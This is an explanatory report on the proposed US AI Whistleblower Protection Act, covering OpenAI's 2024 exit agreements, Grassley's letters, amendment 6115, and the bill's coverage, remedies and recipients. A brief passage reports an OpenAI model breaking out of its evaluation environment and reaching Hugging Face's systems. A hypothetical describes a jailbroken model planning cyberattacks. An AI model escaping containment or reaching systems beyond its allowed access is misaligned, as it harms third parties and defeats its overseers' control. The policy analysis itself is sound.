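# The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and Congress as a Recipient of Safety Reports

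## Why did Senator Grassley propose a law for AI whistleblowers, and how far has it got?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a US bill that would forbid employers to punish workers for reporting AI-related dangers, security lapses or breaches of federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 as S. 1792, and the House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460. It would protect reports to a federal regulator, law enforcement, the Attorney General, Congress or a manager inside the company. As of December 2026, it remains a proposal.

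Whistleblower laws limit what an employer may do in response to a worker's report. Each law specifies what the report must be about, such as fraud against investors or unsafe practices at a nuclear plant, and who may receive it. A report that meets both conditions is a protected disclosure. If the employer fires, demotes, threatens or blacklists the worker because of it, that is retaliation, and the worker can seek a remedy such as reinstatement or lost pay. A worker who has the facts right but is wrong about whether the law covers the subject or the recipient may have no protection. These laws generally don't require the recipient to act on the report.

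### Why existing law covers AI workers poorly

No single federal statute protects whistleblowers across private industry. Congress has legislated sector by sector, usually after something has gone wrong. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, argue for a stronger version of Grassley's bill and take finance as their model case, where the Enron accounting scandal led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Those laws can help someone at an AI company who believes it is deceiving its investors, but they offer little to someone who believes an upcoming model could help an amateur make a pathogen, because that is not a securities matter.

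Federal employees have broader protection under the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. The Act could protect a government scientist testing an AI model, but not the engineer who built the model.

State law fills part of the gap. California's matters most, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. Its general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers every industry, but it protects employees only if they have reasonable cause to believe that their information discloses a breach of a statute, rule or regulation. In 2024 hardly any statute or regulation governed the safety of advanced AI models, so an employee could be right about a danger without having a breach to report. Most other states have the same limit, according to Sayidali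 and colleagues, with New York as the exception. California has since passed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and directly protects some safety reports by AI workers, but only where the risk is "catastrophic". Sayidali and colleagues give that threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the problem with an incident from July 2026, when an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They think it unclear whether any law would have protected a hypothetical employee who saw this coming and warned the government. Breaking into another company's computers may well be illegal, so somebody who reports it afterwards can probably name a law that was broken, but somebody who warns a week earlier, when the warning is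 most useful, has only a prediction.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the letters of 2024

Grassley's involvement with AI began with a dispute over the agreements OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. Until May 2024 these included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company even on the basis of public facts. Those who refused stood to lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as part of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign even though his stake was worth nearly $2 million, by Sayidali and colleagues' account. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that in May the company had voided both the non-disparagement terms and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity. He added that OpenAI had never used that power, though employees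 deciding whether to sign could hardly have counted on that.

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They addressed their requests to AI companies and did not ask for legislation. Among other things, they wanted the companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover concerns about risk, and to set up an anonymous way to raise such concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

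The next complaint went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that polices investment markets. On 1 July 2024, a representative of "one or more anonymous and confidential" OpenAI whistleblowers followed up the formal complaint with a letter to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that its agreements required employees to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that employees had to waive the payments that federal law offers to people whose tips lead to successful enforcement. They wanted the SEC to apply its rule against agreements that impede people from contacting it to OpenAI's documents, not to judge whether an AI model was dangerous.

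Grassley's office soon received the letter too, from legally protected whistleblowers, and shared a copy with the Associated Press, according to the agency's report on ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The Washington Post had already broken the story. Grassley said in a statement that OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements "must change". The SEC did not immediately comment.

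Grassley had objected to similar restrictions in other settings years before he took up OpenAI's contracts. In 2014 he complained that federal agencies were failing to implement a legal provision against gag clauses, and in 2017 he wrote about nondisclosure agreements to the Attorney General and to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal employees' whistleblower complaints.

On 1 August 2024 Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman. His staff had spoken with OpenAI's on 19 July and again on 29 July, he noted, and had requested records. He now asked for answers to three sets of questions by 15 August:

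- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its employment, severance, non-disparagement and nondisclosure agreements? If so, he wanted copies of the new versions.
- How many requests had employees made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities? For each, he wanted records showing which authority, what kind of information, and whether OpenAI had permitted the disclosure.
- How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, on what basis and with what outcome?

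The question about requests was the most pointed, because any number above zero would have suggested that some employees thought they needed the company's permission to talk to the government. Grassley also raised safety concerns, citing a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date. He wrote as the ranking member of the Senate Budget Committee (its senior member from the party then in the minority), so he could ask OpenAI for documents but could not compel it to produce them.

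In response, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Washington Post that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any "national, federal, state, or local government agency". She said that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees in May and had since updated its documents. She had earlier denied that the company cut corners on the GPT-4o tests, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for staff. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI wanted current and former employees to feel comfortable raising concerns.

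These statements partly address Grassley's question about the agreements, but not his questions about SEC investigations or how many employees had asked to contact the authorities. Bourgeois's wording is also slightly puzzling because Congress is not ordinarily called an agency, and a company can rewrite its own policy. Clare Slattery, a spokesperson for Grassley, told the Post that OpenAI had not yet provided the documents his staff had asked for. It is unclear whether the company ever answered the letter. Other members of Congress wrote to Altman at about the same time. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and four colleagues asked in July about OpenAI's safety commitments. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, asked how the company handled whistleblowers and safety reviews.

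New contract language does not stop an employer from firing someone. Sayidali and colleagues point to a case from January 2026, in which OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that her departure had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. These facts alone don't show which account is right, so the case is weak evidence that OpenAI retaliates. It better supports the narrower point that Sayidali and colleagues make, which is that retaliation is very hard to prove and the remaining employees know this. A federal statute would give a worker in that position a place to contest the company's explanation, though it would not make the facts any clearer.

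### The bill and its sponsors

Grassley introduced his bill nine months after the letter to Altman. The bill went well beyond the contract terms he had asked about. The provision that Sayidali and colleagues consider most important would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even where no law forbids the conduct. Federal employees already have roughly the same protection.

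U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The Republicans are Grassley, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri; the Democrats are Chris Coons of Delaware, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Schatz, who had led one of the previous summer's letters. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both from California, introduced the companion bill in the House. Companion bills let both chambers work on a proposal at the same time, but they must pass identical text before it can go to the president.

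The Senate referred S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), which deals with employment law. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he does not control whether his bill gets a hearing or a vote. There is no sign that the HELP Committee has voted on it.

### Amendment 6115 and the defense bill

On 24 June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried a second route, submitting the proposal as amendment 6115 to S. 4784, the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. The act sets policy for the military and authorizes its spending. Congress has passed one for 65 consecutive fiscal years, according to the political news service Legis1, so members try to attach proposals to it that might never get a vote alone. Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment's protections "nearly identical" to those of the bill and thought it the proposal's best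 chance of reaching a vote. They also credit the amendment with covering contractors as well as employees, although the bill as introduced already covers independent contractors.

The Congressional Record (2026) for that day lists more than 230 amendments, including amendment 6115, which the Senate ordered to "lie on the table". An amendment that lies on the table is on file, and its sponsor can call it up once the Senate begins to debate the bill. This differs from a successful motion "to table" a proposal, which kills it.

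That debate had not happened by 1 September, because the Senate had not begun floor consideration of S. 4784. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, moved to take up the bill on the same day that Grassley and Coons filed their amendment. On 14 July the Senate voted on whether to limit debate on his motion, a step that needs a three-fifths majority, normally 60 votes. The vote failed 50 to 46, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). The opposition was unrelated to AI. Legis1 reported that Democrats unanimously opposed the motion because President Trump was continuing military operations against Iran without authorization from Congress. Thune kept open the option of a second vote, and LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026), a log of the bill's progress, shows further motions to take it up on 20, 23 and 27 July.

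The House voted down the first set of rules for debating its version of the defense bill, H.R. 8800, on 30 June, then passed the bill by 216 to 212 on 22 July. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House also arranged for a separate bill on voter eligibility to be sent to the Senate as part of the defense bill, which gives the two chambers another point of disagreement.

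On 18 September, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that follows the defense bill, reported that Congress was preparing to negotiate a single text from the two versions (POGO, 2026). It said the Senate could still hold its own debate but might enter those talks with only the text written by its Armed Services Committee. That would be bad for amendment 6115, because senators cannot add an amendment to a bill they have not taken up. The committee's text does not contain the amendment, since the committee approved it on 10 June, two weeks before Grassley and Coons submitted theirs. The Senate Appropriations Committee's November 2026 summary of the Senate's defense spending bill, *Defense, 2027*, still cites S. 4784 as the year's authorization act, which is weak evidence that no compromise text had replaced the committee's version by then.

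The amendment could still be added to the final defense bill. In several recent years, the leaders of the two armed services committees have settled the final bill in informal talks, sometimes including provisions that neither chamber had voted on. Presidents signed the last three of these bills in the second half of December. Grassley and Coons would have to persuade the negotiators to include their language without the support of a Senate vote.

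The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and S. 1792 and H.R. 3460 will lapse if they have not become law by then. Amendment 6115 would lapse along with S. 4784. Supporters can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it will get a new number, go back to a committee and need to gather sponsors again. Grassley's term runs until January 2029, so he could reintroduce it himself. The Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft, also has whistleblower provisions and might offer another way to pass such protections.

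## What would the bill protect, and what could a worker win?

The bill protects reports of an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". It defines an AI violation as either any breach of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

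The part about federal law applies well beyond AI companies. The bill defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a worker, and the breach can be of any federal law, so a bank employee who reports that a lending model illegally discriminates would have as good a claim as an engineer at OpenAI. The bill excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors and map navigation systems, but only from its definition of an "artificial system". One of its five alternative definitions of AI, "a set of techniques, including machine learning", does not use that term, so these products could still be covered.

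Under the bill, the term "AI security vulnerability" covers only lapses that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. An unsecured server holding the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) of a company's best model would qualify. A flaw that lets users talk the model into misbehaving would not, because it doesn't let anyone acquire the model. A leak of a model several generations old would not qualify either, because that model is no longer state of the art. The worker does not have to show that the lapse broke a law or endangered anyone.

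Workers who turn out to be wrong are still protected if they reasonably believed that what they reported was a violation or a vulnerability. Sophie Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, describes this as acting in good faith, but the bill's standard is slightly stricter. A sincere belief would probably not qualify if no sensible colleague would share it on the same facts.

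### "Substantial and specific danger"

The bill takes this phrase from the Whistleblower Protection Act, the law for federal employees. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point to three decades of case law behind the phrase. The analysis comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank. Sayidali and colleagues, who include three of the same four writers, add in their article that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up.

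However, a vague fear is not enough to earn protection. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) expect that reports about highly speculative future harms will probably not be protected. The existing cases come from government workplaces, so courts would still have to work out how specific a danger from an unreleased AI model can be.

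Bullock and Arnold offer a hypothetical that tests the definitions well. A company trains a model that outperforms its competitors. A routine internal evaluation finds that, with some jailbreaking (prompting designed to defeat its safeguards), the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks. The evaluators believe these attacks could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that employees think users can easily get around, releases the model and publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee confidentially reports the real results to an appropriate government agency.

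Bullock and Arnold think it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken federal law, although a prosecutor might prosecute it successfully after a disaster. The false public statements seem the most likely violation. The definition of a security vulnerability does not cover jailbreaking, which lets outsiders misuse the model but not take it.

The danger provision fits much better, because the evaluators have identified specific attacks by a specific model and expect serious harm. The bill's lack of a damage threshold may also matter. Tens of millions of dollars in damage falls far short of the $1 billion in California's SB 53, though crippled infrastructure might injure enough people to qualify under that law. The company's obvious defence is that it responded by adding safeguards. The employee would answer that this response was not appropriate.

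It is less clear whether the bill protects an employee who contacts the agency on the evening the results come in, before the company has decided what to do. The model is just as dangerous, but the company has not yet failed to respond. Although the bill is meant to encourage early warnings, a literal reading might not protect that report unless the employee already had good reason to think the company would ignore the results.

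### Who has protection, and from what

The bill's "covered individuals" are current and former employees and independent contractors. Their employer may not fire, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass them for a protected disclosure, or discriminate against them "in any other manner" in the terms of their work. The ban also covers the terms of "post-employment", which matters in an industry where people leave with large shareholdings. A company that cancelled a former employee's shares because she had written to a regulator would struggle to deny that this was retaliation.

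The bill would also protect workers who testify in an official investigation or assist one. Gitau and colleagues want it to cover workers who help a colleague make a report, and those who refuse an order they reasonably believe would break the law. Federal employees already have both protections. An engineer who refused an order to falsify a test result, but told no one else about it, might need the protection for refusing orders.

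### How a claim would run

A worker who suffers retaliation would start at the Department of Labor, not in court. The bill borrows its procedure from a law for aviation workers, the U.S. Code's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*, usually known as AIR21. The relevant part is section 42121(b) of title 49. Under it, a claim would go roughly as follows:

1. The worker files a complaint with the Secretary of Labor within 90 days of the retaliation. The department notifies everyone named in it, including the employer.
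2. The department checks whether the complaint makes a prima facie showing, meaning enough on its face to suggest that the report contributed to the punishment. If not, it must dismiss the complaint without investigating.
3. The department has 60 days from receiving the complaint to investigate and decide whether there is reasonable cause to believe it. If there is, it issues a preliminary order, which can put the worker back in the job.
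4. Either side has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing. The department must issue its final order within 120 days of the end of that hearing, and the loser can then go to a federal appeals court.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, would presumably investigate complaints, as it does for aviation workers. Under its rules for similar complaints, administrative law judges hold hearings and the department's Administrative Review Board hears appeals (OSHA, 2015). OSHA's job is to rule on how the worker was treated. In aviation, the FAA, the industry's safety regulator, separately investigates the alleged safety violation, but the bill does not give any agency that job for AI.

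The burdens of proof favour the worker. She has to show that her report was a "contributing factor" in the employer's action against her, but it need not be the main reason. The employer can then escape liability only by showing, with "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. That is a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, which requires showing that a claim is more likely true than not.

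For example, the OpenAI safety executive dismissed in January 2026 had raised objections a few weeks earlier. If those objections counted as protected disclosures, which is not certain, the timing would help her show that they contributed to her dismissal. OpenAI would then need strong evidence that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination allegation alone. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation whenever an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can prove otherwise. California's SB 497 already creates a presumption of this kind.

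If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days of the complaint, the worker can take the case to a federal district court, where either side can have a jury. She loses this option if her own bad faith caused the delay. Many contested cases could qualify, because the 60 days for investigating, 30 for objecting and 120 for the final order add up to 210, not counting the hearing.

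### The 90-day deadline

A worker must file a complaint with the department before she can go to court. The bill sets no deadline of its own for that complaint, but it adopts AIR21's rules and procedures, and the U.S. Code puts the 90-day limit among them. The bill's own, longer time limits apply only to court actions. A worker may not sue more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after she knew or should have known the relevant facts, and never after ten years.

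Suppose a company fires an engineer on 1 March. She has until 30 May to complain to the department. If she files on that last day, she can sue after 180 days, in late November, if there is still no final decision. If she knew from the start why she was fired, her time to sue runs out three years after the firing. The three-year rule seems meant for people who learn the reason late, but an engineer who first learns it in June has probably already lost her claim by missing the May deadline, unless the department or a court excuses the delay.

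The limits would make more sense in a law that let workers sue directly. As drafted, either limit, six years from the retaliation or three from discovery, bars the action by itself, so the earlier one controls and the ten-year cap has no effect. Gitau and colleagues instead read the limits as allowing "whichever is later", up to ten years. Congress could easily fix the larger problem by writing a longer complaint deadline into the bill, as it did for railroad workers. Their whistleblower law borrows the same aviation procedures but gives them 180 days to complain.

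### What a worker could win

A worker who wins must get her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include her legal costs. The department or the court can add any other appropriate remedy. Doubling the lost pay improves on AIR21, which provides only ordinary back pay. The risk of filing is modest, at least before the department, which can make a worker pay no more than $1,000 towards the employer's legal fees if it finds her complaint frivolous.

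How much the doubling is worth depends on what counts as pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. The table uses one lost year of that pay as an example and assumes that half is equity. The example is not a forecast of an award, and it leaves out interest, damages and any change in the value of the shares.

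| | Only cash counts | Equity counts too |
|---|---|---|
| One year's lost pay | $278,500 | $557,000 |
| Doubled back pay | $557,000 | $1,114,000 |

If back pay includes only cash, doubling it gives the engineer just what she would have earned anyway. If equity makes up 57 percent of her pay, she would get about $479,000, which is less than she lost.

The bill does not mention equity. Gitau and colleagues think its wording probably lets a worker recover vested shares and could also cover unvested ones, which she has not yet earned. But courts have often treated losses of this kind as speculative, and in *Shah v. Skillz Inc.* a court held that stock options are not wages. The uncertainty matters most for senior staff, who have the most equity and often the best view of what is going wrong. Gitau and colleagues would add equity to the definition of back pay, while Sayidali and colleagues want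 the bill to state that clawing back equity is a form of retaliation. Either change would be short, but shares in a private company would still be hard to value.

The AI bill offers no reward for reporting, only money for people who have suffered retaliation. The SEC, by contrast, has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold. Luskin notes that Congress typically creates such awards when it passes overarching standards for an industry, which it has not done for AI.

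Gitau and colleagues also object that relief comes only after the worker has won, and propose court orders that would keep people in their jobs while a case continues. They seem to overlook that under AIR21, whose procedure the bill borrows, the department can order reinstatement as soon as it finds reasonable cause, and an employer's objection does not suspend that order. Their concern still has some merit, because the law's enforcement provisions refer only to final orders and an employer might risk ignoring a preliminary one.

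### Contracts that keep people quiet

No contract or company policy could waive the bill's rights and remedies. That includes agreements that require arbitration, a private process outside the courts, before a worker can seek relief. Bullock and Arnold think this clearly resolves the problem of nondisclosure agreements. The clause doesn't mention nondisclosure agreements, but a company could hardly enforce one against a protected disclosure without taking away the right the bill creates.

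The clause does not stop a company from writing such an agreement. An employee whose agreement forbids her to discuss confidential information with anyone has to know about the bill, or pay a lawyer who does, before she can safely ignore that sentence. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in a March 2026 report that broad nondisclosure agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced.

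Securities law deals with this through SEC Rule 21F-17, which OpenAI's anonymous whistleblowers wanted the SEC to apply in 2024. The rule prohibits imposing an agreement that impedes people from contacting the SEC, even if the agreement never silences anyone. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal 2024, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. Under the AI bill, by contrast, a restrictive contract would matter only once a worker had a dispute with her employer, and no agency would be responsible for finding such contracts.

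This gap is closer to the original OpenAI controversy than anything else in the bill. Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose his shares because he refused to sign an agreement, not because he had reported something to the government. The waiver clause would have given him good reason to doubt parts of that agreement, but he might still have had no retaliation claim. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose banning any agreement that workers could reasonably understand as restricting protected reports.

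### What critics would change

The most serious complaint about the bill's drafting concerns the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". Gitau and colleagues call it unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and want to delete it, so that reporting the danger would be enough. They argue that under this wording a worker must show both that there was a danger and that the company responded inadequately, and that any response, "however cosmetic", gives the employer a defence. Nobody knows what counts as an appropriate response, and courts could take years to decide.

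This somewhat overstates the burden, because the worker needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But forming that belief requires some knowledge of the response, and a junior evaluator may understand a test result fully without knowing what executives did about it. Gitau and colleagues allow that the wording may have been a benign drafting choice. It does appear deliberate, since *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the announcement from Senator Chris Coons's office, described the bill as covering "failures to respond to substantial dangers". The sponsors may have wanted to target companies' conduct rather than every known hazard of AI. That aim is defensible, but the "substantial and specific" test already screens out most weak reports, so deleting the words seems better.

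Another complaint is that the only legal breaches the bill covers are breaches of federal law, when most new AI rules come from states such as California, New York and Colorado. A researcher who reports a breach of SB 53 would have to show that the report falls under the bill's danger provision or rely on state law. In California, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code already protects many such reports, so the gap matters most for workers in states with weaker statutes. Gitau and colleagues admit that a federal law protecting reports about state law would create some legal complications. Luskin would also protect reports that a company breached its own safety protocols, such as the allegedly rushed testing of GPT-4o. This would cover broken promises that no law enforces, but it might also lead companies to promise less.

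The bill also leaves out many of the people who test AI models from outside. A researcher at an independent evaluation organisation is protected against her own employer, but not against the AI company whose model she tests, because that company doesn't pay her. An unpaid academic has no employer to claim against. If either reports something embarrassing, the company can cut off her access. Congress has dealt with a similar problem before. Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy protested that the Department of Labor was reading the Sarbanes-Oxley Act too narrowly. The department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of the public company. According to Gitau and colleagues, Congress responded to those protests by extending the law to subsidiaries in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

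Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. That would help invited testers, but not researchers who probe public products on their own initiative. The remedies would also need to change, since back pay and reinstatement are of little use to someone who never had a salary.

For workers on visas such as the H-1B, losing a job can also mean losing the right to stay in the United States. The bill would treat the firing as retaliation, but an order to reinstate someone who has already left the country may come too late. Gitau and colleagues propose work authorization and a stay of removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. They cite the POWER Act as precedent, although that act is also only a proposal.

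The bill imposes no fines, so an employer that loses pays only the worker. Gitau and colleagues doubt that a $600,000 payout would trouble a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. They suggest prison terms for individuals who knowingly retaliate, and civil penalties of up to 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue per violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. Existing law already makes it a crime to retaliate against someone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence, but it does not cover a report to Congress or a warning about a danger that breaks no law.

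Bullock and Arnold like the bill partly because it requires so little of companies, which need only refrain from retaliating. They also noted in mid-2025 that it had met no substantial pushback from industry. Adding fines based on global revenue could change that, but clarifying the treatment of equity or lengthening the 90-day deadline probably would not.

### Does amendment 6115 differ?

The original bill already covers contractors and provides reinstatement and double back pay. Sayidali and colleagues think the amendment to the defense bill improves on it by covering contractors and providing "meaningful remedies", but neither is obviously new. They may have made a mistake. The amendment would extend coverage if "contractors" meant the staff of outside firms, such as evaluators, but they don't quote a clause to that effect.

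Their criticisms suggest that any difference between the amendment and the bill is small. They fault the current proposals as a group for doing nothing about silencing agreements until someone has spoken, for covering only people a company pays, and for not settling whether equity counts. On those points, at least, a worker would be no better off under the amendment than under the bill.

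## Who could receive a protected report, and what could Congress do with it?

Section 3(a) of the bill, as the U.S. Congress published it, protects reports to these recipients:

- "the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General" (clause A)
- "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" (clause B)
- "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress" (clause C)
- a supervisor, or someone else at the company with authority to deal with the problem

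A worker can report to any of them without going to her manager first. The bill does not protect reports to anyone else, and Bullock and Arnold note that this leaves out the media and watchdog groups.

A complaint about retaliation goes separately to the Labor Department. The law against money laundering also separates reports from retaliation complaints, as *Anti-Retaliation Protections*, from the Treasury's financial crimes bureau (FinCEN), explains. If an engineer loses her job after writing to a senator and writes to him again to tell him, she has not filed a complaint, and her 90 days to file one keep running.

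### *Digital Realty v. Somers*

A 2018 Supreme Court case shows that a whistleblower's protection can depend on who receives the report. Paul Somers was a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, which owns data centres. He alleged that the company fired him shortly after he told senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law. He had not told the SEC. Somers sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, which offers double back pay and lets workers go straight to court.

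The Court ruled unanimously against Somers. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC, so its ban on retaliation did not protect Somers, who had told only his managers. The SEC had adopted a rule based on a broader interpretation of the law, but the Court held that the definition did not allow it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect internal reports, but Somers had missed its 180-day deadline for filing a complaint with the Labor Department.

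The courts did not have to decide whether Somers was right about the company. The AI bill would avoid his problem because its list of recipients includes managers. The money-laundering law also covers reports to managers, unlike Dodd-Frank, according to the employment law firm Littler. But a worker who reports to someone not on the AI bill's list could still lose the way Somers did.

### Federal regulators and the Attorney General

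The bill does not define an "appropriate" regulatory official. An SEC official would be appropriate for a report that a company had misled investors, and a Food and Drug Administration official for a report about a diagnostic system. The right official is much harder to name for a warning that a general-purpose model could help an amateur make a pathogen, since no federal agency has general authority over the safety of such models. A worker would be safer relying on clause B, which omits the word "appropriate".

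A regulator's options for acting on a report of a lawful danger depend on its powers. It could ask the company for an explanation, pass the report to another agency, or propose a rule if Congress has given it authority over the product. It could not fine a company that had broken no rule. Sometimes the report would reveal a violation the worker had not noticed. The company in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical publicly misrepresented its test results, which might interest the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices deceptive business practices.

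The Attorney General has a similar problem, because prosecutors can only bring charges over a crime. Even if the company had done nothing illegal, the Justice Department could still investigate whether criminals or a foreign government were trying to exploit the danger. The existing criminal law against retaliation also gives some protection to a worker who reports an actual federal crime to the department. Gitau and colleagues think that law does not cover reports to an Attorney General. That seems wrong for the federal Attorney General, since the criminal code's definition of a law enforcement officer includes federal officials who supervise investigations or prosecutions.

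Some of the officials best able to understand a report may not be on the list. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary government review before release. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the order also directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for assessing the models. The NSA is an intelligence agency, not a regulator or a police force. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the government's centre for testing AI models, calls itself a non-regulatory agency. An engineer who reported a worrying result to the institute could argue that it belongs to the Commerce Department, which regulates exports, but relying on that argument would be risky after *Somers*.

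Congress has already given employees of federal contractors a fuller list of recipients in section 4712 of title 41, which includes inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office and the federal employees who oversee the contract. The section also protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", so some employees of AI companies with federal contracts may already have a protected way to report a danger that breaks no law. It is unclear how far the section applies beyond the contract work.

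### Would a state agency count?

Clause B refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency". The equivalent clauses in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (18 U.S.C. 1514A, as published on govinfo) and the *Anti-Money Laundering Act (AMLA)* refer to "a Federal regulatory or law enforcement agency". The bill's wording is so close to AMLA's that the drafters probably worked from AMLA and dropped the word "Federal".

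The bill's supporters have mostly read it as if the word "federal" were still there. In an interview published by his office, Senator Chuck Grassley said the bill protects disclosures "to Congress or a federal agency or to a supervisor". *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an appeal for support from the National Whistleblower Center, refers to "most federal" agencies. Gitau and colleagues want to add state regulators and attorneys general to the list of recipients, which suggests they think the bill leaves those officials out.

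A court would start with the text, though, and a state Attorney General's office is a law enforcement agency on any ordinary reading. The best counterargument is that the literal wording would also cover foreign regulators, such as the European Union's AI Office, which has its own whistleblowing channel. Congress may not have meant to protect an engineer who sends an American company's test results to that office. A court could avoid that result by limiting the clause to agencies within the United States, which would probably still include state agencies.

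The question matters because a state may be able to do more than the federal government. California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 and can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large AI developers. Reports under that law can already go to the Attorney General's office, as Gantt, a Harvard law student, notes on the labor law blog OnLabor. SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so the AI bill could protect many more people who report to the same office. Their reports would still have to concern something the AI bill covers, and a breach of SB 53 alone does not qualify.

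### Managers

Managers have no legal powers over the company, but they are the only recipients who could delay a launch the same afternoon, and they could do so even if the danger is lawful. The bill covers reports to the worker's supervisor and to anyone else "working for the employer" whom the worker reasonably believes can investigate or address the misconduct. That would include a head of security or a safety team. It is less clear whether the bill covers reports to an outside board member, who may not count as working for the employer. The employees who signed the 2024 open letter also wanted to raise concerns with an independent expert organisation, but the bill does not cover such reports.

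The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is especially awkward for internal reports, because the first person to tell management about a danger gives the company its first chance to respond. A court could avoid this problem by treating the company's earlier conduct as the failure. The sponsors surely did not mean to discourage people from telling their boss first.

The list also works poorly for outside evaluators. Suppose a tester who works for an independent evaluation firm warns the AI company directly that its model is dangerous. Unless that company also pays her, she has not reported to anyone at her employer or to any other recipient on the list. If the evaluation firm then fires her to please its client, it could argue that the bill does not apply.

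### What Congress can do

Congress is in some ways the natural recipient for a report of a danger that breaks no law. It can investigate any subject on which it could legislate, so a committee can ask whether the law should forbid something that is still legal. How much Congress does with a report depends on who received it.

| Recipient | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A single Member | Write to the company, question agencies, speak publicly, introduce a bill | Cannot schedule a hearing or compel an answer |
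| The senior minority member of a committee | All of the above, with committee staff to help; with minority colleagues, call witnesses for at least one day of a hearing | Usually cannot issue a subpoena |
| A committee chair | Open an investigation, hold hearings, put a bill to a committee vote | Many Senate chairs need a committee vote or the senior minority member's consent for a subpoena; most House chairs can issue one alone |

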